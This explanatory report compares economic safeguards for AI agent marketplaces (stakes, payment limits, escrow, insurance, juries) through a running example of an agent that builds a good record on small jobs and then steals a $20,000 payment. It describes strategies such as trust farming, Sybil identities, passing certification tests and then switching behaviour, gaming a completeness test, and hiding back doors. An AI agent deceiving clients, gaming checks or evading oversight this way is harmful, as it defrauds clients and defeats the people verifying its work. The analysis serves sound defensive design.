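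One proposed standard for agent payments separates the agent's fee from the client's money that the agent handles. In its example, an agent charges $2 to exchange $10 into another currency. The agent posts $1 as collateral, and the client pays an underwriter 20 cents to insure against a loss. The collateral alone wouldn't stop a theft. An agent that took the $10 would lose the $2 fee and the $1 collateral, so it would still come out $7 ahead unless the theft also lost it at least that much future income. The client's protection comes mainly from the underwriter, who has to estimate the risk before setting a price.

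The profit from an attack is easier to estimate for a currency exchange than for access to a company's files. Hua and colleagues concentrate on monetary assets and describe the loss of other assets as highly dependent on context. The value of a stolen password, for example, depends on what it opens and who wants to buy it. Durvasula and Roughgarden take the profit from each attack as given, and say that developing tools to estimate it is still an important research problem. They study blockchain services, where much of the money is visible to everyone.

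A marketplace could avoid the estimate by raising stakes whenever misconduct becomes more common. *Augur* (2015), the design for a prediction market, adjusts some of its bonds this way. The bond stays the same if the unwanted behaviour occurs 1% of the time, can fall by up to half if it is rarer, and can as much as double if it is more common. In the running example, one theft in 201 jobs is a rate of about 0.5%, so Augur's formula would cut the bond by a quarter after the client had lost $20,000. Weighting misconduct by value would correct this, but only after the first large theft, and it would still leave out unnoticed data thefts.

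Limiting what an agent can access reduces what it could gain from a betrayal, without anyone having to estimate that gain. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, doesn't need the passwords in the same inbox. If a client can't separate the two, Hua and colleagues expect the client to give agents only low-stakes tasks.

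## Which registries and protocols tie stake to transaction value?

The ERC-8004 draft on Ethereum's standards site contains no rule for the size of an agent's stake, although its abstract describes "security proportional to value at risk" for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. The standard's registries couldn't apply such a rule anyway because they don't store the price of a job.

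ERC-8004 offers a choice of trust models rather than a rule tying stake to transaction value. A client might rely on ratings for a pizza order and ask for an independent check of a medical diagnosis. An agent's registration file can list the models the agent supports, with labels such as "reputation" and "crypto-economic". This list is optional and self-reported. The labels include no amounts, so an agent with $1 at stake can use the same label as one with $20,000.

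The standard mentions stake only for the validators who check the work, so a cheating agent loses nothing unless an outside protocol holds its money.

One argument for leaving stakes to outside protocols, made by a contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, is that a service that returns data carries very different risks from an agent that trades a client's money. The contributor would keep the base standard light and put heavier rules in layers above it. But registration alone does not make security "proportional to value at risk", though a careful client could arrange this.

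### Designs that require the agent's own money

Two recent proposals include a formula that ties an agent's stake to the value of its work. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) sets out a standard contract for agent jobs. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy in which agents from different owners work under rules written into blockchain contracts.

The two systems whose builders wrote in the ERC-8004 thread, AgentChain and AgentBond, also take collateral. So does the reputation-token proposal in that thread. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), agents compete for a task by offering a strategy and a bond.

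| Design | Size of the stake | Can one stake back several open jobs? | When the agent gets it back | Who can take it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | Formula based on the price | No, each contract has its own bond | After a challenge period, once all subcontracts are final | The service holding the money, after a verifier's ruling | Draft text, with software that checks documents |
| AgentCity | Three risk tiers, and a formula based on the job's value | No, each task has its own stake | Once the task counts as complete | A monitoring program or a human panel | Prototype design with pseudocode |
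| AgentChain | Collateral for each task, no amount given | Apparently not | After 24 to 48 hours without a dispute | The contract that settles disputes | Running on Base, according to its builders, with a test-network link to ERC-8004 |
| AgentBond | Bond before work starts, no amount given | Builder doesn't say | Builder doesn't say | Two of three reviewers | Test network |
| Reputation-token proposal | Rises with the value of tasks the agent may accept, no formula | Apparently yes | Proposer doesn't say | A majority of a jury or other validators | Forum post |
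| *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* | Bond that meets the task's requirements | No, the network locks it for the task | After a challenge period with no valid challenge | The outcome of a dispute | Paper |

Only PACT and AgentCity specify how fast the stake should grow with the value of a job, and neither reports a paying client. The reputation-token proposal aims to scale stake with value but gives no rate. AgentChain and AgentBond don't claim to scale their collateral with value.

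### A bond calculated from the price

In PACT, the client and the agent sign a contract that fixes the price, the agent's bond and the test the work must pass. They submit it to a facilitator, a service that holds the money but may not judge the work. The facilitator must refuse the contract if the bond is too small. Otherwise, the client locks the price and the agent locks the bond. After delivery, an independent verifier runs the agreed test. If the work passes, the agent receives the price, but its bond stays locked while anyone can still challenge the result.

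The bond must satisfy

B ≥ P × (1 − q) / q + E

where B is the bond, P is the price, q is the chance that someone detects and proves cheating in time, and E is whatever the client has paid before the verifier rules. To derive this, Sharma compares what a cheat saves with what it risks. An agent that does no work saves C, the cost of doing the job. With probability q, it loses the unpaid part of the price and the bond. Honesty is the better choice if

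q × (P − E + B) ≥ C

The facilitator can't see the agent's costs, but an agent that bids sensibly won't have costs above the price. Replacing C with P and solving for B gives the rule. The table applies it to the $20,000 job.

| Chance of proof | Bond if the client pays nothing before the check | Bond if the client pays $5,000 first | Bond if the client pays everything first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
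| 80% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

The last column matches the running example, in which the client paid in advance. With no future income to lose, the agent needed a stake of $18,000 if proof was certain and $36,000 if the chance of proof was 50%. PACT requires slightly more because it uses the $20,000 price instead of the agent's $18,000 in costs. PACT gives no credit for future income, so a good record earns no discount, and an agent with three such jobs open must post three full bonds.

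By default, PACT's clients pay nothing before the check. An agent that cheats then loses its fee as well as its bond, so the bond can be much smaller than if the client paid first.

Sharma uses the rule to criticise bonds of 10% of the price, which the draft calls the conventional figure. That would be $2,000 on the $20,000 job. Even with the whole price held back, this bond deters cheating only if the chance of proof is at least 91%. If the client pays in advance, the bond is too small at any chance of proof.

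The rule depends heavily on q, which the contract itself declares. If a verifier will check every delivery, PACT treats q as 1 and the formula allows a bond of zero. But a verifier can check every delivery and still miss some bad reports. If it catches only 80% of them, the formula requires a $5,000 bond on this job, but the facilitator would have no reason to ask for it.

The challenge period exists partly for such mistakes. But by then the agent already has the $20,000, and a client who wins a challenge can recover at most the bond, which is $2,000 at the conventional 10%.

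A poorly designed test can also pass an agent that cheats. If the job is to convert a database with millions of rows, and the test measures only the share of returned rows that are correct, an agent could return one correct row and score 100%. PACT therefore requires tests for this kind of work to check completeness as well.

The cost of checking limits where the rule is useful. Sharma expects a verifier to check every delivery when a check costs a small fraction of 1% of the price. At around 1%, or $200 on the $20,000 job, checking a sample is more efficient, but the bond needed to keep fraud low approaches the full price. Above roughly 10%, or $2,000, no bond that an agent would sensibly post gives outsiders enough reason to look for fraud. Checking a database conversion probably costs a small fraction of 1%, but checking a market analysis that an expert has to read closely might cost more.

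PACT also prevents agents from using subcontracts to avoid the bond. An agent that wins the $20,000 job could otherwise subcontract it to another identity it controls, post a tiny bond for that identity, and let that identity fail. Under PACT, the agent that signed with the client still owes the full remedy, whatever happens further down the chain. Its own bond stays locked until every subcontract is final.

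The facilitator signs a record of the amounts paid, refunded and slashed in each finished contract, and a losing agent can't block it. A client could see from these records that an agent's 200 good jobs were worth only $1,000 in total.

None of this has been tested in practice. PACT is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards, and it expires in March 2027 unless updated. Sharma's software can check whether contracts and other documents follow the rules, but Sharma knows of no facilitator, buyer or seller exchanging messages under the protocol.

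### Tiers and a multiple of the job's value

AgentCity sorts tasks into three levels of risk, according to how much of a project's value an agent could take by subverting one task. Ruan and Zhang set the stake with

stake = δ × V / (detection rate × share slashed)

where V is the value of the whole project and δ is the fraction the agent could take. In their central case, the detection rate is 80.5% and a proven cheat loses a third of its stake. An agent that could take everything must then stake about 3.76 times the value of the project. The prototype uses small fixed stakes instead.

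| Risk tier | Share the agent could take | Prototype stake | Formula stake for a $20,000 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5% | $0.38 | $5,640 |
| Medium | 25% | $1.25 | $18,800 |
| High | 100% | $5.00 | $75,250 |

The $20,000 job in the running example belongs in the high tier, since the agent could take the whole payment. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the formula stake as a safety margin, which would make the stake about $226,000. If someone put the job in the low tier by mistake, the $5,640 stake would only deter thefts of up to $1,500.

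AgentCity ties stake to value in its formula but not yet in its prototype. At the same detection rate and penalty, the prototype's low-tier stake deters thefts of up to about 10 cents, and its $5 stake deters thefts of up to about $1.33. Ruan and Zhang describe the prototype's stakes as illustrations of the mechanism and say any deployment with real money must recalculate them.

The published pseudocode doesn't enforce the formula. The function that locks a stake accepts whatever amount the caller names, without comparing it with the task's value. The people who govern the system set the minimum stakes, so they would have to keep those minimums in line with prices.

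Much of the 3.76 multiple comes from slashing only a third of the stake. If a proven cheat lost the whole stake, about $24,800 would be enough to deter the same $20,000 theft. A wrongful ruling would cost an honest agent about $24,800 under either rule, since that is also a third of $75,250, but partial slashing requires the agent to lock up three times as much money.

At 10% a year, locking $75,250 costs about $21 a day. Ruan and Zhang worry that stakes of this size would leave high-risk work to operators that already have plenty of capital. One remedy they suggest for future work is a stake pool, where several small operators combine their money and share any penalty.

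Sharing the penalty would weaken the deterrent. If ten operators contributed equally to the $75,250 stake and split the loss equally, one that stole the $20,000 would lose about $2,480. The pool could take the penalty from the cheat's contribution first, but that would be only $7,525. The other nine would need some way to judge whether that operator was honest, which is the problem the stake was meant to solve.

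The detection rate is the least certain part of the calculation. AgentCity has three agents do the same work and compares the results. In the central case, each honest agent has a 50% chance of catching a bad result, and nobody catches it if two of the three collude. Ruan and Zhang assume that 90% of agents would be willing to collude in a completely open system, and that a registration stake of about $2.50 lowers this to 12%. They acknowledge that neither the 90% figure nor the strength of the stake's effect comes from data.

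If the $2.50 had no effect, the same formulas would give a detection rate of about 2% and a stake of about $2.9 million for the $20,000 job. This case is extreme because few real markets would have 90% of agents ready to collude, and AgentCity's formula gives a registration stake of $2,000 for a project this size, which might keep more cheats out. But it shows that the 3.76 multiple isn't a reliable estimate of what a real market would need. Ruan and Zhang plan to calibrate the figures with observed behaviour. They also note that no stake, however large, deters an attack that the system can't detect.

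AgentCity's pseudocode also releases the stake as soon as a task counts as complete, with no period for complaints. If the three agents approve a bad report and the client discovers the problem a week later, the stake has already been released.

An agent can also recover its registration stake by leaving, if it has no active project. The contract then deletes the agent's reputation score and the link to its human owner. Unless the human panel bans it first, the agent could register again with the standard starting score. Old events would remain visible on the blockchain, but a client relying on the current score would miss them. Registering thousands of identities would still tie up a lot of money, but an operator that resets one identity at a time can reuse the same $2,000.

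### Collateral without a published amount

The builders' accounts of AgentChain and AgentBond don't give enough detail to calculate the stake for the $20,000 job. It could be the $18,000 or more needed to deter the theft, or only $18.

AgentChain at least ties collateral to a particular task. Its dispute period lasts one day, or up to two when the blockchain is busy. This short period keeps the cost of locking up collateral low, but it also makes clients less likely to find a problem in time.

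The short period suits computation, which AgentChain was built for. Its dispute process repeatedly narrows a disagreement until only one step remains to check, and the builders say this takes 11 rounds for a four-billion-step computation. Anyone who runs the same computation can spot a wrong result within a day, but a client who buys a $20,000 business plan may need months to find out whether it was any good.

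AgentBond adds a score that depends on completed payments, disputes and slashing. According to its builder, an agent with a score of 940 has completed more than 30 jobs, handled thousands of dollars in escrow and never lost a bond. The builder says nobody can fake this record because every item is a blockchain transaction. But an operator could hire its own agent through a second identity and get most of the money back, so a real payment doesn't prove that the client was independent.

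The AgentBond score contains more information about value than ERC-8004's average. The bond would still have to cover any job larger than the agent's past work, and the builder doesn't explain how the system sets the amount.

In the reputation-token proposal, agents would post their stake when they register, and an agent with a small stake could not accept a $20,000 job. But the contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread doesn't mention a limit on how many jobs an agent can have open, so one stake might have to cover ten large jobs at once. The proposal would also burn part of any slashed stake, which penalizes the cheating agent but leaves less to compensate the client.

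*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* lets the network give a task either to the first agent that meets the bond requirement or to one drawn at random from all those that do. A random draw could make betrayal harder to plan, because an operator couldn't count on winning the one large job it had been waiting for. The operator could improve its odds by entering several identities, but each would need its own bond.

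*ArcSLA*, a hackathon prototype on a test network, avoids disputes by automatically slashing a provider's stake if the provider misses a deadline. This would penalize the agent in the running example, which delivered nothing. But it would not deter an agent from sending a useless file on time, because that agent would keep its stake.

### What "staking" means on a working marketplace

Olas is a network where agents called Mechs sell AI tasks and other services to other agents, and staking is a central part of it. Its contracts run on Ethereum and seven other blockchains, according to Immunefi, a site that hosts rewards for finding software flaws. This makes Olas further along than most of the designs above.

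But staking on Olas is mainly a way for operators to get paid for being active. Code4rena (2026), which hosted a security review of the contracts, lists "activity-based staking rewards" among the features under review. Olas' *PoAA Whitepaper* describes programmes that pay newly issued tokens to encourage agents to use particular blockchains and applications. If such a programme counted small jobs as activity, it could even help pay for the build phase of a betrayal.

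Olas also uses deposits that work more like collateral. Its *Manage the life cycle of a service* lists a stage called "Terminated Bonded", which suggests that operators' deposits can stay locked after a service shuts down. The stages run from registration to shutdown regardless of which jobs the service sells, so a deposit tied to them wouldn't rise for a $20,000 job unless a separate rule required it.

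Other marketplaces have no such guarantee. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) assesses Agentverse, a platform with a payment system and a basic marketplace where search results show each agent's star rating and number of interactions. Agentverse has no smart contracts to enforce promises about service, and the paper rates this gap as highly severe.

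## Can payment limits or escrow do the work of a stake?

A stake increases what an operator loses by cheating, while payment limits and escrow reduce what it can take. By the earlier rule for sizing a stake, an operator with nothing staked has a reason to stay honest only if its extra gain from stealing is no more than the chance of proof times the future income it would lose. At a 10% profit margin, the extra gain is 90% of the price. If the operator has $3,000 of future income to lose, a limit of about $3,330 on its open jobs deters theft when proof is certain. If the chance of proof is 50%, the limit falls to about $1,670.

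A payment limit caps what clients can lose to an operator that plans to leave, but it doesn't deter the operator, which has no future income to lose.

### Limits that rise with the record

An agent with a permanent limit of a few dollars can't do much business, so several designs raise the limit as the agent earns trust. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for handing tasks to agents that puts transaction caps and mandatory oversight on agents with little trust and few restrictions on those with a strong reputation. They give no amounts for the caps. They warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Under their framework, this could raise the agent's cap too.

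*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) does give amounts. A central service scores each agent from 0 to 100 and assigns it to one of five levels.

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait at the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | Not applicable |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days |
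| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days |

Like PACT, the proposal is an Internet-Draft. It has one author and is not an agreed standard. The current version dates from 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes such drafts, listed Sharif's first version as an individual document outside any of its publication streams.

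These limits cap what an agent spends, but the agent in the running example gets paid. They would help if the client were also an agent, because a client agent at L3 couldn't send $20,000 to anyone, however good the seller's record looked. A marketplace could also apply the same scale to what sellers receive, and the calculations below assume this.

### Why start small?

Economists call the idea behind rising payment limits "starting small". Early jobs put little money at risk, and some dishonest operators reveal themselves by cheating on those jobs. Whether they cheat that early depends on how fast the limit grows.

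Suppose that a marketplace multiplies an agent's limit by g each month and that the agent earns a profit margin m on honest work. A dishonest operator values $1 next month at β today. It can steal the current limit, X, and leave. Or it can work honestly for a month, earn m × X, and then steal g × X. Stealing now is better if

β × g < 1 − m

An operator with a 10% margin and a one in five chance of going out of business each month (β = 0.8) steals at once, while the limit is still $5, if the limit grows by less than 12.5% a month. The client loses very little, and the agents that remain are more likely to be honest. If the limit grows faster, the operator waits, and clients can't infer its intentions from its good work on small jobs.

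Slow growth is hard on honest agents, though. At 12.5% a month, a limit of $5 takes almost six years to reach $20,000.

Rising limits also give an operator a reason not to steal, because a theft today would lose it the larger jobs it would have won later. That reason disappears once the limit stops rising. An operator can plan from the start to stay until then, take one large payment and leave. A schedule that eventually allows a $20,000 job does not screen out such an operator.

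Starting with small payments also works only if new identities cost money. If registering again costs less than $5, an operator can steal $5, register again and repeat at a profit.

### How a patient attacker climbs the levels

Sharif's limits grow much faster than 12.5% a month. The limit per payment rises tenfold from L1 to L2, tenfold again to L3 and fiftyfold to L4. An operator at L3 can steal $1,000 now or wait 30 days for a chance at $50,000. Waiting is more profitable on average if the operator has more than a 2% chance of still being in business by then.

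The score doesn't slow it down much. Sharif averages five measures: whether someone has verified the agent's code, its success rate, its consistency, its time in operation and its history of anomalies. An agent with full marks for code, success and anomalies has a basic score of 60, even if it gets zero for the other two. Each successful transaction then adds half a point, up to a maximum of 30. Sixty $5 jobs, worth $300 in total, would bring the agent to 90, above the 80 needed for L4. The bonus is the same for a $5 transaction as for a $5,000 one, so the score has the value imbalance problem too.

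The main obstacle is the waiting periods, which total 51 days, although Sharif says the climb takes more than 60. On day 51, the agent could accept the $20,000 job, or ten such jobs within the $200,000 daily limit.

Sharif anticipates this attack and calls it "trust farming". One defence is to flag any payment more than five times the agent's historical average. After 200 jobs at $5, any payment above $25 would be flagged. But the draft requires immediate blocking only for repeated payments close to the limit. A single anomaly lowers the agent's score by five points, from 90 to 85 in this case, which is still L4. The flag would work much better if the marketplace held the payment until someone reviewed it.

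In the March version of the draft, Sharif lists the patient attacker as a remaining risk and suggests that two months of legitimate operation may cost more than the fraud brings in. That seems unlikely for an agent that profits from its honest jobs. The agent in the running example earned about $100 during its build phase at a 10% margin, while Sharif estimates a worst-case loss at L4 of $200,000 before detection.

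### Limits based on tests

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) bases an agent's budget on tests instead of its track record. The tests measure whether the agent keeps to its constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it rejects invented facts, and whether its position responds to ethical challenges. The agent's weakest result determines its tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. Results count for less as they age, agents face random retests, and any change to the model cancels the agent's certification.

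Under this system, 200 good jobs at $5 wouldn't raise the agent's limit, so an operator would gain nothing from the build phase. But the tests examine the software, and the operator may be the one who intends to cheat. An operator could pass every test with a well-behaved model, then accept the $20,000 job and switch the agent off.

Baxi's bound on "economic exposure" limits the total penalties in an agent's open contracts, not the amount clients could lose. A $20,000 contract with a $1,000 penalty would use only $1,000 of the budget. Baxi's measure of the whole economy's safety is an average weighted by exposure, so it falls when a worse-than-average agent joins, although Baxi offers a proof that it never falls as the economy grows.

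The design remains theoretical. Baxi gives no amounts for the budgets, leaves their enforcement to future work and calls for simulations or pilots to test the idea.

Both Baxi and Sharif set limits for each agent, so an operator with 100 agents can have 100 limits. Sharif calculates that 100 agents at L1 could spend $5,000 a day, and adds a combined limit for all of one developer's agents. The combined limit works only if the central service knows who the developer is. On an open registry such as ERC-8004, one person can register under many wallets.

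### A limit on a whole group of identities

AgentValve, the protocol that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, limits the total that honest agents can lose across all of an attacker's identities, without having to identify which identities belong to whom. It keeps a network of connections between agents instead of a score for each agent. Each connection has a capacity, in dollars for example, that represents how much one agent trusts another.

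A payment goes through these steps:

1. The client looks for a route to the seller through agents that trust one another. It can combine several routes if none has enough capacity alone.
2. A smart contract checks that the routes can carry the full price. If they can't, it rejects the payment.
3. If they can, the contract sends the money to the seller and reserves that amount of capacity on every connection along the way. No other payment can use the reserved capacity.
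4. The client gives feedback. Positive feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct connection from client to seller, worth the price of the job. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity. Negative feedback destroys it permanently.
5. If the client gives no feedback before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat the result as neutral.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker controls several Sybil identities, and only two connections, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to this group. Every payment from an honest agent to the attacker has to cross one or both of them, so the attacker can hold at most 20 units of honest agents' money in unresolved payments at any time. Creating more identities and connecting them to one another with capacities of 1,000 doesn't raise this limit, because it adds no capacity to the two connections from honest agents.

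The general rule is

exposure of honest agents ≤ total capacity from honest agents to dishonest ones

The bound holds because a payment from an honest client to a dishonest seller must cross from one group to the other somewhere, and it reserves at least its full value there. Two payments can't reserve the same capacity, so the payments at risk can't add up to more than the capacity available between the groups. This is true however the agents are divided into honest and dishonest, so an operator that plans to betray can count as dishonest even while it is still doing good work.

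The idea comes from Bazaar, a system that Post, Shah and Mislove presented in 2011. Bazaar also reserved capacity during a sale and removed it after a report of fraud, but it was designed for marketplaces with a central operator. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to a public blockchain, where many payments compete for the same capacity and searching the whole network inside a contract would be too expensive. AgentValve searches for a route outside the contract, which then checks only the proposed route.

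### What AgentValve would do to the $20,000 theft

A new seller can get its first capacity by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount. The capacity comes from a TrustRoot, one of a few agents that the system assumes to be honest. Suppose the agent in the running example pays $5 and then does a $5 job for each of 200 new clients. Each satisfied client adds a $5 connection, so the total capacity leading to the agent becomes $1,005.

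When client 201 tries to pay $20,000, the contract rejects the payment. This client, or all clients together, could have at most $1,005 at risk with the agent.

The operator would need about $19,000 more capacity to steal the $20,000. It could buy that capacity for about as much as the theft would bring in, or earn it through another $19,000 of honest work. Its own Sybil clients couldn't help it earn capacity, because theirs doesn't come from honest agents. AgentValve therefore makes the size of a possible betrayal depend on the value of past work instead of the number of jobs.

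It doesn't make betrayal unprofitable. An operator that does $20,000 of honest work earns $2,000 at a 10% margin and may then be able to steal about $20,000. To do that, it would have to find one client with routes through enough of its earlier clients, or cheat many clients for small amounts. The victims don't get their money back, because the seller receives each payment in advance. A stake sized to the agent's capacity could cover that remaining loss, and at $1,005 it would be far cheaper than a stake for a $20,000 job.

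### Tests and weaknesses

Zhang and colleagues tested the bound by adding up to 10,000 Sybil identities to two kinds of network, one based on Ethereum payments and one artificial. They compared AgentValve with two rules that set payment limits, one using the number of positive reviews and the other their value. With 10,000 identities, both rules allowed 10,000 times the exposure of a single identity, while the exposure under AgentValve didn't change. This result follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

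Honest clients might often be unable to buy things. The Ethereum network covers 1,055 owners of registered agents and the payments between them from January to August 2026. A route existed for fewer than 2% of possible client and seller pairs, even though Zhang and colleagues treated each payment as if the buyer had been satisfied, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

They then sampled 100 pairs that did have a route and tried payments of up to about $12. At the most permissive settings, half went through. Another 44% would have failed at any setting because the network lacked the capacity between the two agents. A $20,000 payment would almost certainly have failed, since 99% of the connections had capacities of about $4,000 or less.

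A larger network might solve this. In an artificial market with 8,192 agents and six connections each, every sampled payment went through at the same settings. This shows what a well-connected market could do, but the researchers chose the number of connections and the amount of capacity, and real agent markets may not become that well connected.

Admitting a payment over one direct connection costs $0.04 to $0.21 at the Ethereum fees Zhang and colleagues assume. A route with eight connections costs about 2.6 times as much, and positive feedback adds roughly a third to the cost of the direct payment. For a $5 job over a direct connection, the total is 1% to 6% of the price. That total would exceed a typical x402 payment of 5.5 cents, although a cheaper blockchain would reduce it.

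The guarantee depends on clients noticing fraud before the feedback deadline. If a client doesn't, the contract treats the sale as neutral and restores the capacity, so the agent can steal the same amount again. Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as a limit on what is at risk at one moment, not on total losses over time. A longer deadline gives clients more time to find problems but ties up capacity for longer after honest sales.

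A malicious client can also pay through honest agents, leave negative feedback and destroy capacity that others need. The attacker first has to earn trust by paying honest sellers, and the protocol limits the length of each route. If a route can have at most ten connections, $1 paid to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of capacity between them. The attack may cost less than this suggests, because the calculation ignores refunds and the value of what the attacker bought. In the Ethereum network, removing the most important 1% of connections cut off 36% of the pairs that could previously reach each other.

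### What escrow prevents

A payment limit keeps theft small but still allows some. Escrow can remove the gain entirely when an agent delivers no work. Under ERC-8183, the client in the running example would get its $20,000 back at the deadline, and the operator would have earned nothing from the 200 good ratings beyond the fees for those jobs.

The operator's other option is to send a worthless file and hope the evaluator accepts it. If the evaluator catches it, the operator loses the payment as well as any stake, as under PACT. The table uses PACT's comparison but replaces the $20,000 price with the $18,000 the operator saves by not doing the work. It assumes the operator has no future income to lose.

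| Chance of catching bad work | Stake needed if the client pays in advance | Stake needed with escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $20,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $22,500 | $2,500 |
| 50% | $36,000 | $16,000 |

Escrow therefore replaces $20,000 of the stake, using money the client was going to pay anyway. It can replace the whole stake only if the evaluator catches at least 90% of worthless work. The calculation assumes that the evaluator never rejects good work, which an honest agent can't count on, particularly when the client is the evaluator.

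Escrow also costs honest agents money, because they have to pay for the work before they receive any payment. An operator that made $100 from its first 200 jobs can't easily finance $18,000 of computing and other expenses. At 10% a year, borrowing that much for a week costs about $35, if someone will lend it.

### Paying in stages

A client can reduce the financing problem by dividing the job into stages and paying for each one in advance. With ten stages of $2,000, the agent never holds more than $2,000 for unfinished work. An operator that plans to leave would do best to complete nine stages honestly and steal the payment for the tenth. Its extra gain would be $1,800 instead of $18,000, so if proof is certain, a stake of $1,800 is enough.

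This works well for a job such as translating ten separate documents, but badly if the client needs the complete result, because nine tenths of a program may be useless. The client would then lose the $18,000 it had already paid as well as the last $2,000. Checking each stage also costs money. If a check costs $200, ten of them cost $2,000, as much as the agent's entire profit.

### What escrow cannot prevent

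Escrow protects only the money inside it. Suppose an agent places $20,000 of orders for a client and charges a 1% fee. The client can hold the $200 fee in escrow, but the agent needs access to the $20,000 to do its job. The prospect of losing the fee would hardly discourage it from taking the $20,000.

Escrow doesn't protect data either, so it wouldn't stop the agent in the earlier example from selling the client's customer list. One threat that Tomašev and colleagues list is an agent that completes its task but hides a weakness in the result to exploit later. The work does what the client asked for, so it can pass the check that releases the payment.

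Holding the payment for longer helps only with defects that the client would eventually find. Keeping $20,000 in escrow for an extra month costs about $167 at 10% a year, which may be worthwhile for software that has to be used for a while before it can be judged. Escrow is less practical for a business plan whose quality may take a year to judge.

Tomašev and colleagues combine escrow with a stake that the agent posts before it begins. Under the contract, the work counts as good unless the client challenges it during a dispute period. To challenge it, the client must post a bond that matches the agent's stake. If software can't decide the case, a panel of human experts or AI agents does. For example, if the agent staked $16,000, a client with $20,000 already in escrow would need another $16,000 to contest a bad result.

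If the client finds a problem after the dispute period, the agent loses reputation but no money. Tomašev and colleagues expect the loss of reputation to encourage responsible agents to fix their mistakes, but it wouldn't deter an operator that had already left.

### Insurance

Insurance can compensate a client for losses that escrow misses, but published designs for agents give little detail about its price. Tomašev and colleagues recommend insurance for people who take part in agent markets, but they don't propose terms. In the payment standard discussed earlier, the client pays 20 cents to insure a $10 exchange. At that 2% rate, insuring the $20,000 job would cost $400. Ignoring expenses and anything recovered from the agent, the underwriter would break even if one such job in 50 ended in a total loss.

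A record of 200 jobs at $5 doesn't show whether 2% is the right premium for insuring a $20,000 job. An insurer that relied on the agent's average score would make the same mistake as the client, and the operator would still keep the stolen money. But an insurer that covered many clients could see how much they had at risk with the same agent in total, which no client could see alone. If ten clients each asked it to cover a $20,000 job with that agent in the same week, it would see $200,000 at risk and could refuse.

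## Who decides that a stake is forfeited, and who bears the loss?

With insurance, escrow or a stake, somebody must decide whether the agent cheated. For a stake, that decision has to come before the operator gets its money back. *Too Late to Slash* (2026), a study of penalties on blockchains, divides slashing into three steps: someone produces evidence of misconduct, others verify it, and the system takes the money. A client who paid $20,000 for a bad report has no evidence as simple as the two conflicting signatures that can show a validator's misconduct.

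In *Calyx* (2025), a design for private blockchain transactions, a participant that loses a dispute also loses any stake it was waiting to withdraw. Without such a rule, an agent could deliver bad work and protect its stake by requesting a withdrawal the same day.

### Which betrayals can each method prove?

For the $20,000 job, the agent could invent the results of a simulation it was hired to run on the client's data, write a worthless plan for entering a new market, or hide a back door in a piece of software. Disputes over these jobs call for different kinds of judge. In *AGNT2* (2026), a proposed blockchain system for agent transactions, anyone who opens a dispute must label it as computational, qualitative or about an out-of-date record.

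Invented results are the easiest to prove, because a validator can run the same program on the same data and compare. This works only if the program gives the same answer every time, and language models often don't. The validator also has to know which model the agent promised to use. One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that an agent's registration doesn't identify its model, and another contributor replied that clients who care should choose a form of validation that checks it. Validators could save money by re-running a random sample of jobs, but the stake would have to be larger. If they check one job in ten, deterring an $18,000 gain takes a $180,000 stake.

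Re-running a long computation inside a blockchain contract would cost far too much, so AgentChain has its contract check a single step. The builders' figures imply that the two sides divide the computation into eight parts, find the first part whose result they disagree about, and repeat the process on that part. Their four-billion-step example takes 11 rounds, which would be enough for up to 8.6 billion steps. The contract runs the remaining step itself, so the outcome doesn't depend on a vote, and one honest watcher is enough to catch a cheat. But the watcher has to notice the error within the dispute period, and the method shows only that the agent ran an agreed program wrongly, whereas a market plan has no such program.

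In hardware attestation, a sealed area of a processor signs a statement of what it ran. This can prove that an agent swapped the promised model for a cheaper one. *HOT Protocol* (2025), a network that signs transactions for its users, treats hardware-signed logs as evidence for slashing, for example when a member exceeds its agreed rate of requests. A similar log might show that an agent had opened the client's customer list, but not what happened to a copy afterwards. The client also has to trust the maker of the chip.

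A person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge the market plan. Under ERC-8183, the named evaluator does this. In AgentBond, three reviewers see the client's request, the agent's script and the finished work side by side, and two of them can decide the case. They would notice a plan that ignored half the request but might well miss the back door, since Jia Tan's back door went undiscovered for five weeks in a project whose code anyone could read.

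| Method | Invented results | Worthless plan | Hidden back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the work | Yes, if the program is repeatable | No | No |
| Narrowing to one step | Yes, if someone challenges in time | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the agreed program never ran | No | Only if the agent ran the wrong program |
| Named evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator can re-run the work | Often | Only if someone finds it in time |
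| Staked jury | Yes, with evidence from someone who re-ran it | Often | Only if someone finds it in time |

None of the five would reliably catch an agent that did the job well and sold the client's data.

### Can a jury get it right?

If a client and an operator can't agree on an evaluator, they can leave the decision to strangers. Kleros, a system on Ethereum, draws jurors at random from people who have locked up tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and those who don't lose some of their tokens. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) explains that the penalty is there because jurors paid a fixed fee could vote at random without reading the evidence. The designers hope that each juror will vote for the truth, expecting the others to do the same. When *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) appeared, nobody had measured how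 often Kleros juries were wrong.

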